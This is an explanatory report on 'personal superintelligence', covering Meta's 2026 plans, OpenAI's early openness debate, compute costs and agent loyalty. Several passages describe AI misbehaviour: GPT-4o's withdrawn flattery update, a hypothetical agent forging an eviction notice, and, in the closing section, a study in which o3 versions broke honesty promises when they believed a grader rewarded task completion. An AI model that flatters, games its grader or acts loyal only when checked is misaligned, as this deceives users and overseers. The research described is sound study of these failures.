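# Personal superintelligence: individually owned AI systems and the risks of dividing control among many owners

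## What is personal superintelligence, and who proposes it?

Personal superintelligence is the idea that every person should have an AI system that is far more capable than any human expert and works for that person alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, popularized the term in 2025. The founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had argued for a similar idea ten years earlier. Supporters expect wide distribution to make people more prosperous and to prevent any one company, government or machine from dominating the rest. Opponents expect it to give anyone who wants it the ability to cause a catastrophe, and doubt that anyone yet knows how to control such systems.

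A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defines it as a system that thinks far better than people do "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Elektor's *OpenAI*, December 2015). A system that beats everyone at chess, or even at mathematics, but at little else is not a superintelligence.

An AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier labs, mostly keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet. A model whose weights are published for anyone to download is called open-weight, though Zuckerberg and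 many others call it "open source". Training and running models both take compute, or processing power, which is expensive and in short supply.

Many people can use one set of weights at once. Each running copy is an instance, with its own memory, instructions and permissions, so two neighbors can use the same model while their instances store different information. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, spending money or running code, rather than only answering questions.

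### From OpenAI's founding to Meta's first letter

OpenAI began on December 11, 2015, as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges. In the version of the announcement now on its website (OpenAI, 2015), the founders wrote that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and distributed as broadly and evenly as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release on the day of the launch, when the phrase was "as is possible safely", with a word that is missing from OpenAI's page today. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same phrase a day later. Much of the argument since then has been about how widely AI can be distributed safely.

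Elon Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs, explained their reasoning to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk preferred many AIs to a few and wanted to tie them to individual human will. Levy asked whether this would also empower a villain, a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would do the same. He argued that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly stronger than everything else if it went wrong or fell into Dr. Evil's hands. Zuckerberg made essentially the same case in 2026.

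Scott Alexander objected within a week in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident in it, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing. Dr. Amoral is faster and would win unless Dr. Good had a lead. People had hoped that the best researchers would join the careful side and give it that lead, but publication removes it, because Dr. Amoral can download Dr. Good's work and switch it on. Alexander granted that openness makes sense if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, since the world would then contain many roughly equal systems and the main worry would be who owned them. If capability jumps suddenly (a "hard takeoff") or control is difficult, he thought the benefit far too small for the risk, because rich people having better AI seemed to him far less serious than human extinction.

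The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, so a sudden explosion was unlikely and governments could find and stop a secret project. His argument depends on that premise about compute. The philosopher Patrick Lin, quoted by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2015), raised a different complaint. OpenAI wanted a good outcome for all, but he asked who gets to define it.

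Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, conceded much of Alexander's point. In an email to his co-founders, quoted by Willison (2024), he wrote that if a hard takeoff occurs and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps unscrupulous people. He took the "open" in the company's name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, which did not oblige OpenAI to share the science.

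Altman's later description fits that narrower reading. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", he wrote that everyone could eventually have "a personal AI team, full of virtual experts in different areas". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) highlighted that line, and Manton (2024), in *Sam Altman’s The Intelligence Age*, quoted more of the passage, including the part about tutors that would teach children any subject, in any language and at any pace. In that passage, Altman described what people would get done with AI but did not say who would hold the weights.

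In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves and that superintelligence was now in sight. He said others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally toward automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live "on a dole of its output". Meta would instead give each person a system that knows them deeply and helps them reach goals they choose. He expected glasses that see and hear what the wearer does to become people's main computing devices. But he also wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Until then, Meta had been the best-known American publisher of open-weight models, which it released under the name Llama. Its next major model, Muse Spark, came out in 2026 with closed weights, and *Life After Llama* noted that Meta did not even disclose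 the model's size.

### The program of August 2026

Zuckerberg set out the full program on August 10, 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words based on three principles.

Zuckerberg writes that individual empowerment is the source of prosperity. He argues that major steps forward have rarely come from established institutions alone, and gives the Wright brothers in their bicycle shop as an example. He sees the primary purpose of superintelligence as invention rather than automation. Compute will always be finite, he argues, so compute used to automate an existing job can't be used to invent something new, and people will use it for invention if the inventions are worth more. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, an analysis in a marketing trade publication, offers a counterexample from Meta's own accounts. Meta's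 automated advertising suite does work that human media buyers used to do, and its annual revenue rate passed $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Zuckerberg's remaining principle is that safety depends on a balance of power, in which many superintelligent systems with different owners hold one another in check.

Under this program each person would have an agent that works around the clock on their health, career, finances, home and relationships. Billions of people would get free versions, and those who wanted more compute would pay through a "dynamic auction mechanism", which Zuckerberg says would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price. A fully private mode would stop even Meta from seeing a person's information. Meta would resume releasing "some open source models soon". Its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review each release against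 them, because Zuckerberg thinks no one, including himself, should be the sole decision-maker.

These promises bind Meta to very different degrees. As PPC Land observes, Meta either releases a model's weights or does not, and outside engineers can examine encryption claims, but there is no measure of whether Meta's agents serve each person's goals rather than the company's. Meta acted on open models at once. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg*, it announced alongside the essay that it was opening the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, and would open those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

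The auction is the vaguest item and may matter most. Zuckerberg's thought experiments compare a world where one person has a superintelligence with a world where everyone does. They leave out a world where everyone has some access to superintelligence and a few have far more. A person on the free tier and a corporation that buys a thousand times as much compute would both count as having access.

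### Four meanings of "AI for everyone"

People who want AI for everyone often have different arrangements in mind, and the arrangement determines who can change, monitor or switch off a system.

The personal AI team Altman describes needs only access to a shared system. A company keeps the weights and runs the model, and people use it through accounts, as most people use AI now. The company can update the model for everybody overnight, refuse a request or close an account.

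Zuckerberg's central promise is a private agent for each person, with its own memory and instructions. In the private mode, nobody at Meta can look inside it. The person decides what the agent knows and works on, but Meta chooses the model and, in most cases, owns the computers it runs on.

Holding the weights is a much stronger form of possession. Altman had this in mind in 2015 when he told Levy that OpenAI's work would be open source and usable by everyone, and Zuckerberg favors it for some models. Anyone with suitable hardware can run and change the model, and nobody can take it back. Alexander's objection applies fully here, since careless people can download the model too.

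The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wants everyone to govern one system together. His project SingularityNET is building AI to run on a worldwide network of computers with no central owner. According to London Futurists' summary of an interview with him, he said the development of human-level AI should be "more like Linux or the Internet than Windows". *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* rejects what Goertzel calls the corporate fortress. It also rejects an "uncoordinated swarm" of open-weight models, because anyone can download those, strip out the safety training and run the result alone. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel wants "everyone's thing to be more powerful than anyone's thing". To achieve this, he proposes that the network split the component that chooses each next step of reasoning into secret pieces and spread them over many machines. The machines would compute each choice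 jointly, and none would ever hold the whole component in readable form. A thief who copied some of them would get a much weaker system.

Goertzel acknowledges several weaknesses in his plan. An outsider who watched the network's outputs for long enough could train an imitation. The protection is weak in the network's early stages, and an authorized group of participants could still put the system to bad use. If votes are allocated by financial stake, the largest holders can control them, and he calls robust collective governance a design goal, not a guarantee. Goertzel and Zuckerberg both argue against centralization, but their plans are nearly opposite in one respect. Participants in Goertzel's network would have a say in a single shared system instead of each having a superintelligence of their own.

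Zuckerberg's essay does not clearly separate shared access, private instances and open weights, and he counts all three as distributing superintelligence. They disperse power to different degrees. If a billion private instances all run one company's model, a flaw in that model or a decision by that company affects all of them at once. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt, writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, make the related point that Meta could expand what its users can do while strengthening its own market position and control.

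### Meta's interest in the argument

Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, argues that the essay's policy proposals "map neatly to Meta's commercial interests". Building data centers faster may help Meta's compute rental business. Chip export controls hold back Chinese competitors to its open models. Looser rules on training data would help it in lawsuits brought by writers and artists, and legal protection for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) would let it use stronger labs' models to improve its own. Newton also contrasts Zuckerberg's praise of democracy with the four political action committees that Meta has created to fight state AI regulation, and the $65 million it plans to spend in 2026. He discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor.

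PPC Land found no mention of advertising in the essay, though advertising brought Meta $59.36 billion in the second quarter of 2026. An agent that shops for a person will constantly deal with firms that pay Meta to reach that person. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, recalls the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Trajano and Luyt note that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidized Facebook access in developing countries as a matter of social and economic rights. They write that Facebook was the main beneficiary, and that UN investigators documented the platform's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Trajano and Luyt do not claim that subsidized access caused the harm, only that fast expansion with poor moderation let it grow.

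Zuckerberg had also written that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, while Meta builds it for individuals. Seven weeks later, Meta (2026) launched an Enterprise Platform to help businesses use AI. The launch does not flatly contradict the essay, which also promised to serve small businesses, but it makes Meta look less unusual than Zuckerberg had said.

All this is a good reason to discount Zuckerberg's assurances wherever people must take Meta's word, but not to reject the proposal. OpenAI's founders made much the same case on behalf of a non-profit that had no advertising to sell. Newton concedes that concentration of AI power "really is terrifying". Lin's earlier question to OpenAI, about who defines the good outcome, also supports Zuckerberg's proposal, because people disagree about how to live and any single system that served all of them would have to rank some of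 their values above others. The practical benefits do not depend on Meta's motives either. For example, a patient expert tutor would greatly help a child whose parents cannot pay for one.

Newton's more serious complaint is that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power, when the question is whether anyone can control the systems. He also writes that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle a harm that society cannot recover from by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Both objections would apply even if Zuckerberg had no financial interest in the matter.

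### How near today's products are

Meta launched its first personal agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8, 2026. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, called it an early but big step toward personal superintelligence, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Muse can buy things with a one-time card number, turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and recall friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It is free to start but requires a payment card, and by the autumn Meta also offered it in Canada and Mexico, tbreak reported. Meta has a $100 plan for heavier use, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*.

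Muse is less private than the private mode described in the August essay. Each person's agent works in its own virtual machine, a sealed-off portion of a larger computer, but Meta owns that computer and by default may use people's queries to its models. Axios notes that users can turn this off. Muse Glimmer avoids the problem by running on the user's own machine, but it needs 24 to 32 gigabytes of available memory. The Irish Times' *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI* (2026) was written on a laptop that could not have run Muse Glimmer.

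Meta also did not lead the field in 2026. *Life After Llama* reports that Muse Spark entered the Intelligence Index, a ranking of models by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in fourth place. The index compares models with one another and does not define a threshold for superintelligence. In August, Osmonbekov quoted an eMarketer analyst, Minda Smiley, who called Meta a laggard in AI. The Irish Times points out that Muse Glimmer has to be smaller than most AI models so that people can run it at home.

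## What would a person own, and what would it take to run it?

A person who runs Muse Glimmer at home has the model's weights on a disk and can keep them for good, while a person who uses Muse has an account that Meta can change or close. Both could call what they have a personal AI. Owning such a system has several parts, and a person may have only some of them.

The weights determine what the model can do, and the hardware determines whether it runs and how fast. The stored memory contains what the agent has learned about its owner, such as past conversations, plans and the names of friends. The instructions set its tasks and limits. Accounts for email, banking or shopping let it act, and without them it can only give advice. Control over the running system is the power to switch it off, move it to another host, or keep the old version when a new one comes out.

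Three arrangements divide these parts differently between the person and the company. In a rented cloud service, such as Muse today, the company can read what passes through the model. A sealed cloud instance, which is roughly what Zuckerberg's private mode would be, runs in protected hardware on the company's computers, so the company can't read the conversation. The third is an open-weight model on a machine at home.

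| Part | Rented cloud service | Sealed cloud instance | Open-weight model on one's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company holds them | The company holds them | The person holds a copy and can alter it |
| Hardware | The company's | The company's | The person's |
| Stored memory | On the company's servers, where it can read them | On the company's servers, but locked against it | On the person's own disk |
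| Instructions | The person's, within the company's rules | The person's, within the company's rules | The person's alone |
| Accounts the agent can use | The person grants access; the company can watch and block | The person grants access; the company can end the service but can't watch | The person grants access; only the bank or shop can refuse |
| Switching it off | The person or the company | The person or the company | The person |
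| Moving it | Memory only, if the company allows export | Memory only, if the company allows export | The person can copy everything to another machine |
| Refusing an update | Only if the company keeps the old version running | Only if the company keeps the old version running | Always possible |

The sealed instance gives a person secrecy, which is worth a lot, but the company can still end the service, as it can with the rented one. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future*, a critique of the August essay, argues more generally that people can have a free agent and still depend on a company for the model, the computers, the login, the rules and the updates. It asks for "the right to leave, not merely the right to log in", through standards that would let people take their identity and their agent's accumulated knowledge to a competitor.

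For most people, the right to move an agent's memory to another service would probably matter more than holding the weights. After several years, an agent's memory of its owner would be hard to replace, and a person who couldn't take it with them might stay with a worse service. Handing over memory is also much easier for a company than handing over a model, because the files are small and reveal few trade secrets.

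Full ownership also has drawbacks. A company that finds a security flaw can fix every copy it rents out overnight, while a person who runs a model at home has to hear about the fix and install it. Nobody fully owns the accounts an agent uses, because a bank can refuse to deal with any agent, wherever it runs.

### What the hardware costs

Downloading a large open-weight model costs almost nothing, but running one is expensive. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses Kimi K2.6 as its example. The Chinese company Moonshot released this model with open weights in April 2026. It has one trillion parameters, a parameter being a single one of the numbers that make up the weights. Storing each in 4 bits, or half a byte, takes

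1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB.

Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory, so holding the 500 GB of weights alone requires sixteen cards.

The cheapest RTX 5090 in Germany cost over €5,200 in September 2026, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026), about two and a half times Nvidia's list price. Sixteen would cost more than €83,000. At the $5,000 minimum in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, sixteen would cost $80,000. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* reports third-party sellers asking as much as $9,500 per card, which would raise the total to $152,000. None of these totals includes the computers that hold the cards. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found in November that graphics card prices overall had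 risen 35% in three months.

Sixteen cards is also a slight underestimate, because the model needs memory for the conversation it is working on and each card needs some for its own software. With the allowances Epoch AI used in a 2025 study of gaming cards, 0.54 bytes per parameter and about 2 GB of overhead, the count rises to nineteen. Newer models are larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). At 4 bits each, those would take 1.4 terabytes, or 44 cards. Owners can use fewer cards by moving part of a model into slower memory or storing each parameter in fewer bits, but this usually reduces speed or quality.

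A data center also has the advantage that its users share the machine. Models produce text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and for every token the chips must read weights out of memory. When several hundred people are waiting for answers, the chips can read the weights once and use them for everybody. Epoch AI works this out for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, with requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 tokens out. If B people share the rack, computing their answers takes about 1.5 × B milliseconds, and moving the data takes about 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds, of which 869 are spent reading weights. The two jobs can run at the same time, so the slower one determines the total time. They take equally long when B is about 869, and up to that point each added user increases the rack's total output. The calculation is idealized, and Epoch AI lowers its throughput estimates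 after comparing them with real measurements, but it explains why one household can't run a large model nearly as cheaply as a company can.

Renting the same model costs far less than buying the hardware to run it, so people who buy the hardware are paying for control. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 on coding work, or $12 per million, including the charge for input. Epoch AI also estimates that Meta's employees, who are heavy users, average around a million output tokens a day. At that rate, the $80,000 for sixteen cards would pay for about eighteen years of rented use.

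### How far behind an owner would be

The best models are not for sale, because frontier labs do not release their weights. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked back for the most recent date on which the world's leading model was not clearly better.

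The measured lag depends on the definition of "not clearly better." Because scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

Even six months may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Labs also hold back some of their strongest models, so the comparison leaves those out. Later studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven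 months for hacking and computer security in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. Six to ten months seems a fairer working figure than four.

That figure is for open-weight models of any size, most of which won't fit in a home computer. Epoch AI last estimated the lag for models that fit on a single gaming card in August 2025. It calculated that an RTX 5090 could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters, one twenty-fifth the size of Kimi K2.6. It then fitted one trend line to the best models of that size and another to the best models in the world, and measured how far apart they were in time. The small models trailed by about six months on one composite index, seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and twelve in a ranking based on people's preferences between answers.

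These results probably overstate what small models can do. Developers often tune them for particular benchmarks, and the calculation assumed short conversations of 8,000 tokens, while an agent that works through long documents needs much more memory. Ahmad Osman, who promotes local AI, is less optimistic than the 2025 trend would suggest. In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on one RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. GLM 5.2 was itself behind the closed models, so the full lag behind them would be longer.

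Whether a year's delay matters depends on what the person wants to do. Home users today do useful work with models that would have been the best in the world a year or two ago. But in the August essay, Meta's chief executive called even a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable" in the competition between AI developers. If that is right, people with models six months to a year and a half old probably could not keep the owners of the newest ones in check.

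### Why equal access would not mean equal ability

Even if everyone had the same model, those with more compute would get much more out of it, because a model's results improve with the compute it uses while working. With more compute, it can reason for longer before it answers, try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or split a large project among a thousand instances.

A simple calculation shows how much repeated attempts can add. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, attempts are independent, and someone can recognize a success, then the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

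1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 5%, a person who can pay for only one attempt has a 5% chance of success. Twenty independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 64%, and a hundred raise it to over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may make the same mistake every time, and many tasks have no quick check for success. Paying for more attempts helps most in areas such as mathematics, programming and hacking, where a computer can test the answer.

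Zuckerberg relies on this effect when he writes in Meta's essay that the police and the military will be able to contain criminals because they will have more compute and so get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". By the same argument, a corporation would have an advantage over a customer it was suing. Zuckerberg expects courts to become fairer once everyone has a superintelligent lawyer. Serious Insights replies that the same software would not give people equal money, time or evidence, and that a flood of machine-written claims might favor whoever could afford the best expertise and compute.

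People with the same open-weight model can still differ in what they can do with it, because running it costs money. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model anyone can download for free, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser in a controlled test. Each attack cost about $1,000, and not everyone can spend the roughly $6,000 needed for all six.

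Better models also cost more per token. According to Epoch AI, in May 2026 Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.6, while OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 scored 8 points higher on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. In November, Bogaart et al. put the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, 22 points above Kimi K2.6.

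The price of any fixed level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. So a person with little money will be able to afford better and better AI. How much that helps depends on whether the person is competing with somebody. A child learning fractions needs a good tutor, and is no worse off if a richer child has a better one. But in a lawsuit or a negotiation, the other side's compute matters as well.

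### Meta's auction

Zuckerberg's auction for extra compute is supposed to keep prices low and direct Meta's capacity to "whatever people collectively find most valuable". He doesn't explain how it would work, but a common type of auction fits his description.

Suppose Meta has ten hours of computing to sell. A law firm wants eight of them and would pay up to $40 for each. Five individuals want one hour each, and would pay up to $30, $25, $20, $15 and $10. Every winner pays the same hourly price, set by the highest losing bid. The firm gets its eight hours, the two highest-bidding individuals get one each, and all of them pay $20 an hour. No lower price would work, because a third individual would then want an hour too, bringing demand to eleven hours.

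Now the firm takes on a bigger case and wants all ten hours. It gets them, the price rises to $30, and individuals get none. The auction has still done what Zuckerberg promised if "most valuable" means whatever people will pay most for. Serious Insights objects that an auction measures willingness and ability to pay, so a company training an advertising system could outbid a researcher working on a rare disease.

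Auctions have some merit when capacity is scarce, because the company has to ration it somehow. Anthropic has lowered its customers' quotas at busy hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times, according to Epoch AI. An hourly price could ration capacity more flexibly, and people whose tasks could wait until night might pay very little. Whether the scheme was fair would depend mostly on how much compute Meta gave everyone before the bidding, and Zuckerberg doesn't say how much the free version would include. Meta would also affect the price by deciding how much capacity to auction and how much to keep for its own advertising and research.

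### How many people could have one?

Epoch AI calculated how much text the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's main AI chips at the time, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, and they could produce between 150,000 and 7 million tokens a month for each person on Earth. The range is wide because long inputs take far more computation. The low figure applies when the model reads 128,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, as an agent may in the middle of a long programming job. Each person could then run about 150 such steps a month, or five a day. With short questions, each person could get about 7,000 answers a month.

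An equal share would be plenty for a chatbot but very little for an agent that works around the clock. Meta's employees already use about a million tokens per person per day. That is roughly fourteen times an equal share, if everyone's requests are of the medium length that Epoch AI assumes for coding.

Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Demand may be growing faster. Epoch AI's rough indicators in May suggested a tenfold increase each year, and it expected a shortage in which the largest models go to the most profitable work while ordinary users move to smaller ones. It did not expect those users to end up with worse models than they had before, because small models improve so quickly.

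Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, counted agents instead of tokens. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits AI chip production, so they used projected memory shipments to estimate how many chips would be made and how many agents those chips could run. They concluded that two years' production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart puts the upper bound at nearly 2 billion.

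The world has more than 8 billion people. On these estimates, the new chips could run a top-quality agent for a few percent of them, or one that needs less compute for less than a quarter. Sharing would let the same chips serve many more people, because most people don't need an agent working all day. If each person's agent worked two hours a day, at different times, twelve people could share the capacity needed to run one agent full-time. The supply of chips could also grow. Going from 100 million agents to 8 billion takes an eightyfold increase, which would need about three years at last year's growth rate of 4.6 times a year, or four and a half at 2.6 times. By then, though, the best models will be different and may need more compute.

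Within a few years, Meta and its competitors could plausibly offer everyone an agent as good as today's best. Offering everyone the best agent available at any given time would be much harder, and the balance-of-power argument depends on something close to that. Most of the agents would also run far from their owners. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so most people elsewhere would depend on computers in a country where they can't vote on the laws.

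## Whose goals would a personal agent follow?

Suppose a landlord tells her agent to get a tenant out before the lease ends. An agent built only to get her what she wants would look for whatever works, which might include forging a legal notice. An agent that follows its maker's rules might refuse because the company doesn't want to help with evictions. A law-following agent would offer the tenant money to leave but wouldn't forge anything. An agent built around some general conception of the good might ask where the tenant would go and then side with the tenant.

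User alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals of the person it serves. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) call this intent alignment, the more common term. They call an agent value-aligned if it also obeys ethical limits that its user can't override, which the developer usually chooses. They regard intent alignment as an unsolved technical problem because current training methods can't guarantee that an advanced agent will do what its user intends.

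A user's intentions aren't always clear. A man who has asked his agent to help him stop gambling may order it at two in the morning to deposit $500 in a betting account. The agent must then either undermine his goal of quitting or overrule the person it works for.

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg defines alignment as ensuring that agents share a person's goals and values, "not our company's". He thinks most labs use alignment to enforce one central set of values. His example is a model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school because it considered standardized testing unethical. The complaint has some basis, as O'Keefe and colleagues recall that in early 2024 Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw white couples, though it drew couples of other races. Google said it had not intended this, so Gemini was failing to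 follow Google's wishes as well as its users'.

Zuckerberg's agents would also have "important legal and safety boundaries", but he doesn't say what they are or who would decide a disputed case. Presumably Meta would, at least for the models it hosts. The landlord would then choose her agent's goal, and Meta would limit how the agent could pursue it. Other labs' products already work roughly this way, though Meta might allow more than they do.

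### The argument from mass adoption

Zuckerberg also argues that widespread use would itself show that alignment had succeeded. His reasoning goes like this:

1. People will adopt agents only if they trust them with sensitive details and tasks.
2. They won't trust agents that act against their interests.
3. So billions of people will adopt personal agents only if developers have solved alignment.
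4. If billions of people are using and scrutinizing such agents, developers must therefore have solved alignment with individuals' interests.
5. That should be enough to establish the balance of power that keeps everyone safe.

Step 3 follows only if people can tell when an agent acts against them. They will drop an agent they catch cheating them, but a disloyal agent they trust could spread just as fast as a loyal one.

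People also adopt technology they don't trust much. The computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni predicted that society would reject autonomous agents unless there was a credible way to make them safe. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that the prediction has not come true. Another example is Meta's own apps, which Casey Newton, in Platformer, calls hugely profitable but "more tolerated than they are admired".

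Mass use can still expose rare faults that a company's own tests would probably miss. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one task out of a million. A company that tries it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. If a billion people each give it one task a day, the fault appears about a thousand times a day. This supports Zuckerberg's argument for rare faults that are obvious when they happen, such as a payment to the wrong person. But someone has to recognize and report the fault, and in his fully private mode only the user could do that.

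Users are poor judges of some faults. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model flatter people excessively. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the case as evidence that alignment techniques often fail in leading models. Users had, in a sense, been scrutinizing the model, and they rewarded some behavior that was bad for them. Scrutiny also helped to correct the problem, since other users complained and OpenAI reversed the change within days, but subtler flattery might have lasted longer.

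An agent that works around the clock is useful because nobody has to watch it, but its owner can't judge what she doesn't see. If it books a flight, she sees the ticket but not the cheaper flight it passed over.

### When the provider has something to sell

A personal agent may pass over a cheaper product because its provider earns a commission on a more expensive one. Suppose two equally good vacuum cleaners cost $100 and $104, and the maker of the more expensive one pays the agent's provider a $10 commission. The provider has trained the agent to choose the product with the lowest price after subtracting half of any commission. The agent therefore treats the $104 vacuum cleaner as costing $99 and recommends it. The buyer spends an extra $4, but she will probably never find out because the vacuum cleaner works well. A billion such purchases would cost buyers an extra $4 billion and bring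 the provider $10 billion.

The numbers are invented, but any company that earns from advertising or sales has this incentive. Skeptics cited in The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg's 'personal superintelligence' pitch lands as a Rorschach test* see Meta's plan as new branding for its advertising business, though the article includes no measurements of the advice Meta's agents give.

Zuckerberg's private mode wouldn't remove the conflict. Encryption can stop Meta from reading a conversation, but Meta still trains the model and could train it to favor certain sellers without seeing what a particular person asked. Outsiders could test for this by asking an agent the same shopping question thousands of times and changing only the brand names. If the agent more often recommended brands that pay higher commissions, that would be good evidence of bias.

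Competition would also help, because a person could ask another company's agent for a second opinion. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agrees with Zuckerberg that open models are important. But he told Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems designed by Meta, even fully open ones.

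Some legal scholars want a duty of loyalty for AI. Lawyers and trustees are fiduciaries, so the law requires them to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. More than forty scholars discussed extending this duty to AI at a meeting in Cambridge in August 2025. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet every condition that traditionally justifies fiduciary duties. The duty could fall on the companies that develop and provide the systems, or on the AI systems themselves. Anthony Aguirre, who now heads the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, explored the second option with co-authors in 2020.

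A duty on companies looks more practical, since a company has money to pay damages and an agent doesn't. The duty could force a provider to disclose the $10 commission or give it up. A buyer would still have to prove that the commission influenced the advice, and tests that switch the brand names might be the only way to do that.

Loyalty to the buyer also doesn't protect anyone else. At the workshop, Sebastian Benthall argued that an agent works within a network of relationships. On this view, it might be better for the agent to owe duties to many parties, perhaps including the general public, and to balance them. That could protect the landlord's tenant. But someone would have to decide how much the tenant's interests count against the landlord's, and Zuckerberg objects to companies making that kind of decision for their users.

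### Loyal, or loyal while somebody is checking

An agent can seem loyal in every test without having learned to be loyal. Labs train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. One model may learn to do what its developers intended, while another learns to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two act identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

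*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. Researchers from OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. They planted the beliefs through training because a capable model might recognize a stated preference as a test.

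They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The planted beliefs shifted behavior by 16 percentage points in the earlier version and 78 points in the later one.

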